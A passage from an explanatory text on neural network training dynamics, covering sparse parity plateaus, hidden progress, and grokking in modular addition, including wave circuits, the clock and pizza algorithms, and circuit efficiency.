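Large starting weights remove the wait, and one large layer is enough. Suppose a starts at 2 and b at 0.001, with s = 1. The slope for b is large from the first step, so b quickly climbs to about 0.49 while a barely changes, from 2 to 2.06. The network behaves almost like a one-layer network whose only weight is b. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found in simulations that plateaus became gradually shorter with larger random starting weights. (In grokking, large starting weights can instead prolong the delay.) Stepwise learning usually comes from small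 starting weights, but Zhang and colleagues also produced plateaus from large ones, which they chose so that a linear network would act like a narrower network. The loss fell immediately, then went through flat stretches and drops.

The basic linear account also doesn't include a memorised solution that a rule could replace. It describes a network that starts with almost no knowledge, so it models the random-to-rule form of the claim. The *Supplementary Information* states that its mathematical solution does not apply if the network already has substantial knowledge. Its rises depend on remaining training error, but the late climb in grokking begins when almost none is left. The linear network also learns what animals have in common before it learns facts about the canary, whereas a network that groks memorises individual examples before it learns the general rule.

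## How a network finds the relevant inputs while its loss stays flat

In the linear networks of the last section, training amplified patterns that were already visible as correlations between inputs and outputs. Sparse parity is the standard test of whether gradual training can find a rule without such correlations. Each input is a row of n bits, and the label depends on whether an odd or even number of k chosen bits are on. Nothing in the input marks which bits were chosen. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of chosen bits. Knowing any one or two bits doesn't help predict the label, because the number of chosen bits that are on is still equally likely to be odd or even.

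Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples usually leave only the right one. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the set from a number of examples proportional to n. Finding the set is harder with gradient descent because it uses averages over examples, and here those averages contain very little signal.

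### The slight advantage of the relevant weights

Code each bit as +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off. For k = 3 the label is then the product x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 when an odd number of the three are on. Take a hidden unit that outputs 0 unless its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and above the threshold outputs the excess. Its outgoing weight is u. While the network's output is still close to zero, the average push that training gives to the unit's weight wᵢ is proportional to

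u × average of [x₁x₂x₃ · xᵢ · (1 if the unit is active, 0 if not)]

For a relevant bit such as x₁, the factor x₁ appears twice and cancels because x₁² = 1, leaving x₂x₃, a product of two bits. For an irrelevant bit, nothing cancels and the product has four bits. A unit that responds to a sum over all 50 bits usually correlates more strongly with a product of two of them than with a product of four, so training changes the relevant weights more. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, call this difference a Fourier gap.

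The first row of the table gives the gap when all 50 weights, u and the threshold are 1. The unit is then active when more than half of the bits are on. The later rows show what happens as the three relevant weights grow from 1 while the others stay fixed. The last column is the best possible accuracy when guessing the label from whether this unit is active.

| Relevant weights | Push on each relevant weight | Push on each irrelevant weight | Best accuracy from the unit |
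|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | −0.0001 | 50.1% |
| 3 | 0.0070 | −0.0013 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 0.0098 | −0.0031 | 57.7% |
| 9 | 0.0062 | −0.0036 | 67.7% |

The initial push is too small to detect in a single training step. Each example contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the average, so the accumulated push on a relevant weight takes about 340,000 examples to match the typical size of the accumulated noise. But the push always has the same direction, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Once the relevant weights grow larger than the irrelevant ones, the unit depends more on the relevant bits. By the second row the push is six times as strong, and the irrelevant weights shrink in the meantime.

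Accuracy lags far behind the growth in these weights. When the relevant weights have tripled, their three bits contribute at most 9 to the sum in either direction, while the other 47 bits add a random total that is typically about 7. The unit's activity is therefore almost no help in predicting the label. Even a unit that ignored the irrelevant bits would reach only 75 per cent accuracy, because the label alternates as the number of positive relevant bits rises from 0 to 3, and a single threshold can switch only once. The network needs several such units, with outgoing weights that combine them correctly. The effects of growth in the two layers also multiply, as in the S-curve of layered networks, which makes the final rise in accuracy even steeper.

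### Progress or blind search

Barak and colleagues tested this on two-layer networks of different widths, single neurons with specially shaped response functions, transformers, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. The networks received fresh random examples at each step, so accuracy always measured performance on new inputs. Typically, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose abruptly to 100 per cent, though a few set-ups showed no plateau.

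On small problems, the training time grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. If that power were exactly k, doubling the number of inputs would multiply the time by 8 for k = 3 and by 16 for k = 4. This growth rate is close to the theoretical limit for methods that learn only from approximate averages. A network that drifted at random until it found the right set would show similar growth, since there are about n^k sets of k inputs to try, so the training time alone is not enough to tell whether the network made gradual progress or found the set by luck.

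Other evidence also counts against the idea that the network finds the relevant bits by luck. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily during the plateau, in a way that distinguished these runs from training on random labels. When they repeated training from the same starting weights with different examples, the runs finished at similar times, whereas a memoryless search would produce finishing times with a standard deviation about as large as their mean. They also proved that, for some architectures, the Fourier gap is enough for gradient descent to find the relevant bits.

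The term "hidden progress" comes from this work, and later researchers looked for similar measures in networks that learn modular addition. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) also found that features in these networks changed while the training loss stayed nearly flat.

### A theorem about useful features on a plateau

Weights can move far without making the network more useful, so their movement is only indirect evidence of progress. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, proves a stronger result for a different kind of task. Each input consists of d numbers drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the target depends only on r hidden directions in the input, much as parity depends only on k of the n bits. Kumar scales the target so that a network always outputting zero has a loss of 1.

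The theorem concerns two-layer networks that start from very small random weights. During a plateau on which the loss stays close to 1, the input directions that most affect the network's output come to match the hidden directions. A match score from 0 to 1, based on the worst-matched direction, rises from at most 0.25 to nearly 1. The hidden units also become much more useful on this plateau. If they were frozen and new outgoing weights of limited size were fitted, the error would be nearly 1 at the start of training but only about 0.6 at a later checkpoint on the plateau. The original network never receives these refitted weights, but later in the same run its loss falls below every value on the plateau.

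The loss can stay flat during all this because the layers' weights multiply. Scaling every weight in such a network by 0.01 scales its output by 0.0001 but does not change the direction of any unit's incoming weights. A network with tiny weights can therefore turn its units' incoming weights towards the relevant inputs while its output remains negligible.

The assumptions are restrictive. Training uses exact averages over the whole input distribution, as if the network saw infinitely many examples at each step. The target must be a sum of functions with a particular cubic-like shape, one for each hidden direction and with similar strengths, which excludes parity. The conditions on network size and starting weights are enough for the proof but far from practical. The guaranteed fall in the loss is also tiny, less than one ten-millionth of the starting loss by Kumar's formula for the simplest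 target in the family. The theorem proves that a network can learn something useful while its loss stays flat, but not that a steep drop follows.

Kumar's experiments suggest that the effect extends well beyond the cases covered by the proof. In small networks with 16 inputs and 32 hidden units, trained on 21 targets with 50 random starts each, the loss eventually falls visibly. One target outside the theorem multiplies a smooth gate on one input by a second input. For this target, the average match rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates and the refitted error fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss was still close to 1. Many units responded to mixtures of the two relevant inputs, so a network can find the right inputs without giving each its own unit.

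A second theorem covers SwiGLU units, which multiply one weighted sum by another that has passed through a smooth gate. It applies to a wider range of targets, but guarantees only that the network's most influential direction lies close to the relevant directions. Whether the loss must later fall is still an open question.

### Seven explanations of a plateau

Plateaus also occur after a network has learned part of a task. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) uses a task in which each six-character string has K possible four-character answers, and a two-character selector determines which is correct. A model that does not use the selector can do no better than give each of the K answers equal probability, which produces a loss of log K (about 3.0 when K is 20). The loss of a small transformer with about 600,000 weights reached this level within a few hundred training steps,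 typically stayed there for thousands more, and then fell to nearly zero.

Sahasrabudhe tested seven explanations, rejected six and judged the last inconclusive:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustments for different strings cancel out | More strings, longer wait | No effect |
| More answers per string make the task harder | Larger K, longer wait | No effect at a fixed dataset size |
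| The model learns strings one by one | Some strings solved early | None of 200 above 80% accuracy halfway through the wait |
| Noise carries the model over a barrier | More noise, shorter wait | Longer wait |
| Wrong labels dislodge the model | Shorter wait | Up to 16 times longer |
| The task needs no nonlinear units | A linear network also escapes | No escape in 30,000 steps |
| The loss surface becomes more lopsided as K grows | Ratio of steepest to escape curvature rises with K | Inconclusive |

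The wait depended instead on the total number of examples. With 10,000 examples, it was about 1,600 steps whether K was 5 or 36, and with 20,000, it was about 3,950.

Noisier training escaped the plateau more slowly. This is the most surprising finding, because researchers often propose noise as a cause of escape. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, which increases noise, lengthened the wait from 2,100 steps to 7,550. Smaller batches are also noisier, and the smallest batch size needed 1.8 times as many examples as the most efficient one. Sahasrabudhe found that the plateau was a saddle point whose escape direction curved about 500 times more gently than its steepest direction. The proposed explanation is that noise mostly shakes the weights along the steep directions and disrupts the slow drift along the gentle one.

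This evidence is only suggestive. Most of the comparisons use one seed, and where Sahasrabudhe ran three, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22 and 71 per cent of its mean. With 20 answers per string, the three-seed average wait rose sharply, from 5,750 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003, but with 5 or 10 answers it showed no steady increase. A higher learning rate changes the size of each step as well as the noise. The result for wrong labels is even harder to interpret, because wrong labels corrupt the relationship that the model has to learn.

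The experiment also found hidden progress. About halfway through the plateau, shuffling the selectors between examples began to raise the loss, so the model had started to use the selector well before its performance improved. Successive weight changes on the plateau pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a similarity of 0.04, where 1 means identical. This rose to about 0.8 when the loss dropped. The low similarity could come from random wandering or from a small consistent push buried in noise, as in the parity calculation. It is less clear which part of the model was changing. Disabling any single attention head before the drop raised the loss by only about 0.02, although one first-layer head mattered more than the others during the drop.

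The model improved on all the strings within a fairly narrow period, which suggests that they share a circuit for using the selector. But the model still has to store the answer for each pair of string and selector, so its success on these pairs is not evidence of a rule that extends to unseen ones.

### Where the mechanism breaks

The push on the relevant weights weakens quickly as k rises. For k = 5, taking out one relevant bit leaves a product of four others, so in the 50-bit unit above the initial push falls from 0.0011 to 0.00007. Detecting a push about 16 times smaller through the noise takes about 245 times as many examples. More generally, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that ordinary fully connected networks need at least on the order of n^(k−1) steps on fresh examples. For 50 bits, n^(k−1) is 2,500 when k = 3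 and 6.25 million when k = 5. One variant of gradient descent needs very few steps, but each step uses a batch of roughly n^(k−1) examples, so it still needs about as many examples overall. Barak and colleagues found that for larger n the training time rose even faster than their results on small problems implied.

For large k the plateau can be permanent in practice. Shoshani and Shamir study two-layer networks with random Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with added noise. They prove that the average push on the weights shrinks exponentially with k, so the weights move mostly at random and escaping the plateau would take exponentially many steps. Their proof requires k to be at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the size of the network and the length of training, so k usually has to be in the hundreds or more. The result holds even for the parity of all n bits,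 where there is only one candidate set and no search is needed. The failure lies in the training, since the network could represent the answer with k + 1 hidden units of moderate weight.

Removing poor local minima from the loss surface would not solve this problem. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped model that can represent the parity of all n bits, and proves that it has no poor local minima of the relevant kind. But from a state in which the model has half-learned the parity, every downhill path has order at least n/2, so for 50 bits, a small move of size ε lowers the loss by no more than about ε²⁵. These obstacles depend on the training method, however. Zhao points out that such lower bounds apply to noisy gradient descent but not to every form of training on individual examples, and Shoshani and Shamir cite work in which a contrived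 network learns any parity by Gaussian elimination.

Flipping a fraction p of the labels at random weakens the push further, multiplying its average by 1 − 2p. Flipping 10 per cent of them raises the number of examples needed by about half, and flipping 40 per cent raises it 25-fold. Barak and colleagues found that networks could still learn from noisy labels, but far more slowly. Gaussian elimination, the easy alternative to gradient descent, no longer works when labels are noisy. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm, gradient descent included, learns noisy sparse parities in time that grows more slowly than n to a power proportional to k.

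A network trained on a finite set of examples can also memorise wrong labels. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained plain layered networks and transformers on parities with half of the bits relevant. The plain networks often memorised noisy labels and did badly on clean test examples. The transformers handled noise better but had more difficulty as the number of bits grew. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied noise in the inputs instead of the labels. Transformers learned sparse parities better than LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, but failed on noisy true-or-false functions more generally. The researchers traced this failure to a bias towards simple functions.

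A simple feature that correlates with the label can make the relevant inputs harder to find, even when the labels are correct. A two-layer network normally needs only slightly more than a constant multiple of n examples to learn a parity of two bits. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that this many examples is no longer enough if the data also contain such a feature.

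It is hard to tell from a network's loss or accuracy whether it will ever leave a plateau. Paren's transformers stayed at 50 per cent accuracy for all 10,000 training steps on an 18-bit parity when every example was new. With a fixed set of 80,000 examples, they scored only 50.1 per cent on test examples after 10,000 steps, but 100 per cent after 100,000. The linear network in Sahasrabudhe's experiment had an equally flat loss, but more training could not have helped because it cannot represent an answer that depends on the combination of the string and the selector.

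## How a rule forms in a network that has memorised its examples

Most of the parity networks stayed at chance until they found the relevant bits, whereas a network that groks fits its training examples before it generalises. Researchers have studied grokking most closely with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. With a modulus p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and their p² sums fill a square table. Researchers train a network on some cells of the table and test it on the rest.

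Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. Resemblance is therefore no guide to new items, as it is on the balance scale. A stored answer doesn't help with any other sum, except perhaps the same sum reversed (4 + 3 for 3 + 4).

### Grokking as first reported

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables for addition, division and other operations. In their best-known result, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 answered nearly all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million. The loss on this held-out half rose until about step 100,000, which would normally be a reason to stop training, and then began to fall.

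This is an extreme case, because long delays were typical only when the training share was close to the minimum the network needed to generalise in the time allowed. When the network trained on more of the table, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together. Power and colleagues measured the effect on a 14,400-cell table for combining rearrangements of five objects. When the training share was between 25 and 30 per cent, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to 99 per cent held-out accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. Cutting the share from 30 to 25 per cent therefore made the median time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

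Some networks memorised their examples but did not generalise within the time allowed. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, modulo 97, this happened even when the network trained on 95 per cent of the table.

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of networks trained on addition. In some of the plots, the numbers formed a ring, but the researchers did not work out how the networks used it.

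### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a network's weights to work out the algorithm it had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each epoch was a single step on the whole training set. The network soon fitted its training pairs, and its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs.

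The algorithm places the numbers evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the sequence goes round the circle as a goes from 0 to p. The network's first layer converts each symbol into the cosine and sine of its angle. These values form waves that repeat k times over the same range.

The attention heads and hidden units then combine the waves for a and b. Writing w for 2πk/p, they approximate two trigonometric identities:

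cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so the score for c is an ordinary weighted sum. The score is highest when c equals a + b, apart from multiples of p. The network then adds up the scores from several frequencies.

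Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, for which the right answer is 2. With k = 1, the number 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The identities give −0.81 for the cosine of the combined angle and 0.59 for its sine, which is the position of 2 on the circle, at 144°. The scores are:

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
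| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With only the frequency k = 1, the right answer scores 0.69 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding k = 2 widens the gap to 2.5, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other.

Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113, any single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. None of these steps uses a particular training pair, so the algorithm works equally well on all 12,769 pairs.

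### Testing whether the waves produce the answers

Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the trained network's computation to test whether it uses the waves in its weights or whether they are just a by-product of training. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any of the five main frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, and removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent.

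Nanda and colleagues found the same dependence in the hidden layer. Its output affects the answers almost entirely through ten combinations of hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each main frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, each using waves of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. These tests show that the correct answers depend on the wave circuit.

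*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) describes a different intervention, on networks that were still training. A network's weights, taken together, form a vector with a length and a direction. The researchers combined the length from one run with the direction from another and continued training. The frequencies in the finished network matched those of the run that supplied the direction. The delay before grokking followed the run that supplied the length, but only weakly.

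### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change before its accuracy does. Both start by splitting the network's scores into waves. Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves for a + b at the five main frequencies are kept. It falls as these waves become able to give the right answers on their own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the five main frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network comes to rely on the waves even for pairs it has already memorised.

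| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Over 8,000 epochs, the network gradually switched from using stored answers to using waves on its training pairs, while the ordinary measures hardly changed. Held-out performance jumped only during cleanup, when the network lost the memorised components that were still affecting its scores. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and favours the wave circuit because that circuit needs smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, although the division run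 by Power and colleagues grokked without any.

Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network, so nobody could have calculated restricted loss during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive progress measures this way and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Choosing the frequencies in hindsight also makes restricted loss look somewhat better, because it removes much of the noise that the network itself had not yet removed. Excluded loss is less open to this objection because it rises only if the network's answers depend on those frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure predicts when the jump will come.

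In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) proposes a measure that does not require knowing the algorithm. It takes the network's activity on held-out pairs, just before the output layer, and divides the average squared distance between groups with different answers by the average squared spread within each group. An alarm goes off when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95 per cent, which happened between steps 4,200 and 5,900. But 95 per cent is near the end of the climb, so accuracy may already have been rising when the alarm went off. The lead was much longer in a single run on rearrangements of five objects, at 14,800 steps out of 20,200.

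The boundaries between phases may also depend on the network. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on three-quarters of the addition table modulo 23 and found one phase of memorisation followed by two of generalisation. In the memorisation phase, the network also got its training pairs right in reverse order, because it adds its two inputs together, but it failed on other new pairs. In the next phase, held-out loss dropped sharply while the weights were still growing overall and weight decay was removing the weaker frequencies. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and accuracy rose slowly towards 100 per cent. Both this paper and Nanda and colleagues' describe gradual change, but in Nanda and colleagues' network the total size of the weights was already falling throughout circuit formation, before held-out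 loss dropped.

### Where the waves come from

He et al. also explain how waves can arise from random weights. Any list of p weights is a mixture of waves of every frequency, so an untrained hidden unit already contains a little of each. Training makes them all grow, but a wave grows faster if it starts larger and if its position in the unit's incoming weights lines up with its position in the outgoing weights. Growth also brings the two positions into line, so an early lead widens quickly, and one frequency, determined by the random starting weights, ends up dominating the unit.

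The proof assumes very small starting weights and hidden units that square their input. The main analysis also assumes that the network trains on the complete table, so it explains how waves form but not the delay in grokking. The result does not hold for every network. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one hidden unit need not settle on a single frequency.

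A single unit gives poor answers even when its wave is perfect, because its score contains terms that depend on the wave's position as well as the useful term cos(w(a + b − c)). Across many units with different positions, the unwanted terms largely cancel. For an ideal network with every frequency present and evenly spread positions, He and colleagues calculate the scores for 3 + 4 modulo 23. The right answer, 7, scores 10.5 on their scale. Two wrong answers, 6 and 8, score 4.75 because they are twice 3 and twice 4, and all the others score −1.

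The cancellation improves with the number of units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built from waves at random positions gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as units are added. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built such networks for addition modulo 97 without training them. They scored 4 per cent with 16 hidden units, 75 per cent with 128 and 98 per cent with 256.

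### How much of the rule a memorising network contains

Swaroop's main experiment suggests that much of the algorithm can be present in a network that gets almost every new pair wrong. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 units and were trained on 30 per cent of the table, with up to 30 per cent of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. In most hidden units the weights formed square waves, which switch between a high and a low value, rather than the smooth waves that Nanda and colleagues found. Even in networks that never generalised, when a unit had a clear wave, the wave's position in the outgoing weights was almost exactly the sum of its positions in the two sets of incoming weights, as the addition algorithm requires.

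Swaroop then read off each unit's frequency and positions and replaced its weights with perfect waves, square in the incoming weights and smooth in the outgoing ones. Held-out accuracy changed as follows:

| Wrong training labels | Trained network | After replacement with perfect waves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
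| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The replacement supplies part of the solution by giving every unit a clean wave of standard strength. But it takes the frequencies and positions from the trained network, and these have to match across layers for the answers to be correct. Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights and concluded that it does not produce correct answers by itself.

The figures in the table come from the end of training, after up to 500,000 steps. They show that a rule can remain hidden beneath memorised errors, but not that it forms early. The evidence for early formation comes from checkpoints Swaroop saved when each network first reached 99 per cent training accuracy. At that point, the trained networks scored near zero on held-out pairs, but the versions with perfect waves already achieved substantial accuracy. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the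 network has already encoded while memorising.

This seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the network did not use its final frequencies during memorisation, but the two studies used different networks and different tests. Swaroop's procedure detects correctly aligned waves even if they are too weak or noisy to affect the answers, whereas excluded loss detects them only once the answers depend on them. Both findings could therefore be true of the same network if the waves align early and become strong enough to affect the answers later.

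### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve modular addition in ways that seem to differ from Nanda and colleagues' algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and appeared to use the algorithm above, which they called the clock because it adds angles. The other had constant attention, so it could not use its attention heads to multiply the waves together. Instead, it averaged the two numbers' positions on the circle, which gives a point inside it. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from that line. They called this method the pizza because the regions around these lines are shaped like slices.

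The two algorithms give different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor weakens the pizza algorithm's output when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the network cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Using several frequencies compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually closer at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the ordinary network.

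With only one circle kept, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they varied attention strength and network width. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and others did not use circles at all. If this account is right, "the rule" a network learns describes its answers, and several computations can produce those answers.

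McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed how different these computations are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they argue that the computations are versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In its exact form, the theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only one of them, 10, also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Waves narrow down the candidates less strictly. In the p = 5 example, the wave with k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the wave with k = 2 gives them to 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 gets a positive score from both.

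McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. A modulus ten times as large needs six. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly this way if the network had more than one hidden layer or learned its own representation of the inputs. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation used every available frequency, a number about half the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

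In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the clock does not arise naturally. They examined the input to the first hidden layer in hundreds of networks, and in two of Zhong and colleagues' trained models. Networks with ordinary or constant attention produced the filled disc expected of a pizza. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them, produced a doughnut-like surface that keeps the two angles separate. The disc is a flattened version of this surface, so they regard all the networks as using the same family of representations.

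This result is strong evidence that the networks don't use two unrelated algorithms at the first hidden layer. It doesn't show that they all treat every pair alike at the output, where Zhong and colleagues found the clearest differences. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies one of their output tests to networks trained modulo 31. The test gives a low value if the right answer's score depends mainly on the difference between a and b, and Zhong and colleagues classified networks below 0.6 as pizzas. Every network in the newer study scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Those trained by ordinary back-propagation needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95 per cent of their accuracy, compared with 9.3 for those trained by an alternative method called DFC.

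Wave algorithms also appear in other tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds one in a transformer trained on modular multiplication, which becomes addition of exponents if each non-zero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so their product is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that grokked addition with pictures in place of numbers. These are still small, exact tasks with a neat mathematical structure. In a review published with *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, Nanda wrote that people often overrate the original work, and that a small model and a clean task had made the algorithm unusually easy to recover.

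## Why the rule replaces memorised answers, and when it does not

A network that has memorised its examples can still lower its training loss by widening the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. That usually takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. Both pressures keep changing the network, but neither obviously leads to a rule.

### The cost of memorising

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay favours the rule because it is more efficient than memorisation, meaning that it produces equally large scores from smaller weights. They treat the network as containing two circuits, one that stores the training answers and one that computes the rule. Training with weight decay minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, and it can reduce this total by strengthening the more efficient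 circuit and letting the other shrink. If the rule is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

Which circuit has the smaller weight-decay penalty depends on the number of training examples. Each memorised answer needs some weight, which adds to the penalty, whereas the rule covers new examples without any extra weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that memorising adds 0.1 units of penalty per example and the rule has a penalty of 50 units in total. Memorising 300 examples then gives a penalty of 30, less than the rule's, but memorising 1,000 gives 100, twice the rule's. The penalties are equal at 500 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this illustration. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so they are still equal at 500.

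Varma and colleagues measured how large the weights must be to produce scores of a given size, separately for memorisation and for the rule, in one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. Some networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise. Others trained on so much of the addition table that the wave circuit contributed over 95 per cent of the size of their scores. The memorising networks needed larger weights for scores of a given size as the dataset grew, while dataset size made no difference in the others. The weights needed varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than the rule did.

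From this account, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network could also lose the rule, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table and then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero. Final accuracy dropped sharply around a particular dataset size, and the curve was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. This is impressive evidence for the account, because all the remaining examples fitted the rule and the network had no new ones to learn.

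Varma and colleagues also suggested that a network trained near the critical size might settle on a mixture of both circuits. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12 to 16 per cent of the table, and at least six ended with clearly middling held-out accuracy (83 per cent in one case). This evidence is weaker because the theory permitted such mixtures but did not require them, and because many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. They guess that many of the mixed networks would also have generalised fully with more training.

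The explanation has two gaps. It assumes that networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorise answers but does not explain why, and it depends on weight decay, although some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does.

### Fixed features first, new features later

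Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that does not need weight decay. It concerns a network's features, the quantities that its hidden units compute from the input. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output is approximately

output at w ≈ output at w₀ + (slopes at w₀) × (w − w₀)

As long as this holds, the network behaves like a linear model whose features come from its random starting weights. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change. The two-weight network with one large starting weight was lazy, because nearly all the fitting came from changes to the other weight. A large network can fit its whole training set through lazy training, but random features seldom suit the rule, so it usually does badly on new inputs.

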